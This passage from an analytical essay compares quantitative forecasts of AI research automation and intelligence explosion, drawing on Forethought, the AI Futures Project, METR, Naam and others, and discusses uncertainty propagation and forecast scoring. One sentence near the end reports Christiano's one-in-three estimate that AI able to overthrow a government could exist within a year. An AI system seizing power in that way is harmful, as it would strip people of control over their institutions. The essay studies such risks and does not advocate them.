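The fourth parameter, p, is the exponent on research labour, or λ(1−ε) in the notation above. A p of 0.3 is reasonable, since 900^0.3 is 7.7, close to the median speed-up. Forethought uses three months as the recent doubling time for software, so an 8× speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. With an r of 1.2 and a limit 32 doublings away, the recursion gives 10 doublings after three and a half months, 16 after six months and 22 after a year. The seventh doubling is the fastest, at ten days, and the twentieth takes a month.

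At the recent rate, 22 doublings would have taken five and a half years. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this counts as about 2.8 years of overall progress in one year. Other inputs change the result as follows:

| Change to the inputs | Years of overall progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Initial speed-up of 2× | 1.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 32× | 3.4 |
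| r starts at 0.4 | 0.9 |
| r starts at 3.6 | 4.0, reaching the limit after about three months |

Forethought's own simulation, which draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, gives about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year and about a 20 percent chance of fitting more than ten. The second figure depends heavily on how far software is from its limit, because ten years of progress can't happen in one if little room is left. Forethought has the least evidence for this input. It estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning, but how much further it could improve is largely guesswork.

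A longer recent doubling time gives fewer doublings but, surprisingly, more years of progress. A few months earlier, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had settled on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency. With that figure and the same 8× speed-up, the recursion gives only 16 doublings in the first year. But because each doubling counts for six months, they would be worth eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall.

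Doublings every ten days are also hard to reconcile with training runs that last for months, since a better algorithm can't make an AI smarter until someone trains a model with it. Forethought tries a variant in which some of the software progress shortens training runs, and says its broad conclusions hold. The AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training run in August 2026 and found that this slowed take-off somewhat.

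### Whether today's loop is strong enough

Forethought asks what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining, which in their model requires

return on research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per factor of e in efficiency > 1

Assuming a return of 1 and using the slope of 6.5, they calculate that each ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive. Spreading the 4× uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 gives only about 9 percent per point, or 56 percent of the strength the loop needs. They think the 4× figure is itself very likely too high.

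In his September post, Naam argues that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The two conclusions are closer than they look, because Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives Naam's range if the uplift is smaller. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true uplift in spring 2026 at about 1.6×. It also matters whether uplift counts in full or only in proportion to labour's weight in research, for which 0.55 is one estimate:

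| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Loop must be stronger by, if uplift counts in full | Loop must be stronger by, with a labour weight of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.6× | 5.2× | 9.5× |

So the disagreement is mostly about how much AI was helping researchers by spring 2026. METR's November findings suggest that the top row is now closer to the truth, at least at Anthropic.

An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The AI Futures Project's uplift method implies such a rise. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months while ECI gains 15 points a year, each ECI point adds 5.5 percent to coding speed at an uplift of 2× and 8 percent at 4×. The gain per point never passes 11 percent, however large the uplift gets. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the limit is 16 percent, barely above the threshold. In this calculation, faster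 coding alone would therefore be unlikely to start a self-sustaining acceleration. The AI Futures Project's fast take-offs also need AI to acquire research taste, the judgement to pick experiments worth running.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the research effort gained per point in another way, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number they put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 15 percent, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share, so outsiders can't check how close any company is to 15 percent.

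The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can only improve one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check. Revenue could strengthen the loop, because better AI brings in more money to buy chips. A calculation with fixed compute leaves this out.

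### The input behind each forecast

The forecasts disagree partly because they answer different questions, and partly because each depends mostly on one input.

| Forecast | Result | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | About 60 percent chance that three years of progress fit into one, after full automation | r with compute fixed |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI takes over AI research in 2027 | How fast uplift grows |
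| Naam | Loop 5 to 10 times too weak | How much AI helps on real research |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 9 percent per ECI point, against a threshold of 15 | Research effort gained per ECI point |

Forethought's median r of 1.2 is four times the frozen-compute figure of 0.3 that Ho and Whitfill got from OpenAI's staff and compute. Both estimates allow for fixed compute, but Forethought also adjusts its estimate upwards because better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. A forecaster who accepts Ho and Whitfill's figure should expect progress to slow after the initial jump.

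Naam's result is a weaker objection to Forethought than it first appears, because he measures the loop while people still do much of the work. The loop could become far stronger once people no longer slow down the rest of it. His evidence bears more directly on how long full automation will take.

### Carrying wide intervals through

Each input has a wide interval, but if the errors are independent, they rarely reach their extremes together, so combining all the high ends or all the low ends gives too wide a range. For example, if the central forecast is a wait of 16 months, and the distance to the milestone could be off by a factor of 2 either way and the pace by a factor of 1.5, combining the extremes gives 5 to 48 months. Adding the logarithms of independent errors in quadrature (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a factor of 2.2, or 7 to 36 months.

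Simulation is easier for a longer chain. The forecaster draws a random value for each input, runs the whole calculation, records when the milestone is reached, and repeats this several thousand times. The share of runs that reach it before 2030 is the forecast probability.

Simulations have to sample some inputs jointly. The efficiency rate is one step in the timeline, but the estimate of r also depends on it, and it limits how many ECI points a factor of e in compute can be worth. If a simulation samples these three inputs separately, some runs will combine slow efficiency growth with a high return that only fast growth could justify. The simulation will then underestimate the chance that an early arrival comes with a fast take-off, or a late arrival with a slow one.

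A simulation can't add information that its inputs lack. Forethought draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives every doubling of r within that range the same probability. This choice alone sets the chance that r starts above 1 at ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58 percent. Halving both ends of the range would cut it to 27 percent, so the ranges are worth checking before the output. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in its specific numbers and publishes the tool so that others can enter their own.

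### Counting each source once

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The comparison of real progress with *AI 2027* also agreed fairly well.

The methods share too much for their agreement to count as four confirmations. All three put their milestones on the same projected path of effective compute, and the same people chose the parameters. The uplift method relies on Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected with Anthropic's capability index, and the comparison with *AI 2027* also includes uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its forecasters may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views, and that one of them saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

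Averaging three independent estimates reduces the error to 58 percent of the error of one. If the correlation between each pair is 0.7, the error falls only to 89 percent, about the same as averaging 1.25 independent estimates. The AI Futures Project combines the methods as a weighted mixture, in which each simulated future uses one method. This is sensible because the final range then includes the disagreement between methods. Narrowing the range afterwards because the methods agree loses some of that benefit.

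METR's report creates the same risk, because METR based its view that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration partly on interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff. A forecaster who updates on METR's conclusion and then again on the staff polls counts some of the same opinions twice.

### Scoring the revisions

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because its forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, the forecasters thought that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

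The December and November revisions both depended on how much AI speeds up research before it automates it. METR's findings imply an uplift of roughly 3.7× by October, but that explains only part of the latest change. In the simple uplift model with a five-month doubling time, it moves the automated coder from May 2028 to about December 2027. Lifland's median moved by about three years, so he has probably also changed his view of how fast uplift will grow. Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter, but he puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, uplift has risen less than METR's figures suggest.

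Past forecasts help show how much weight such revisions deserve, but they are easy to score wrongly. In August the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, with AI's contribution to research the furthest behind. By November its forecasters thought METR's findings put that contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Similarly, Lifland's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he moved his median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August he thought 2030 looked like the better forecast. By November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027, which makes both dates look late.

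Scoring a scenario is also different from scoring a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. If AGI arrived in 2029, their scenario would be wrong but their forecast could still be good. Scoring a forecast fairly requires its full probability distribution, a written test for each milestone and the conditions attached. The AI Futures Project's dates now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so nobody can score those dates directly if governments or companies slow it down.

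Short-term predictions are more useful because they resolve sooner. In spring 2026, Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80 percent time horizon of around six hours. Naam reported in September that METR had measured three hours. Todd's estimate was one doubling too high, or about four months of progress at the current pace. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15× to 1.3× during 2026. That range now looks too low for Anthropic.

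Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's vague prediction in a form that people can check, and gives it about a 6 percent chance. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

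One outcome rarely settles who is the better forecaster. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50 percent, the evidence would favour him by 2.5 to 1 if the explosion happens and Erdil by 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. Their predictions for 2027 will distinguish the two forecasters sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, whereas Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
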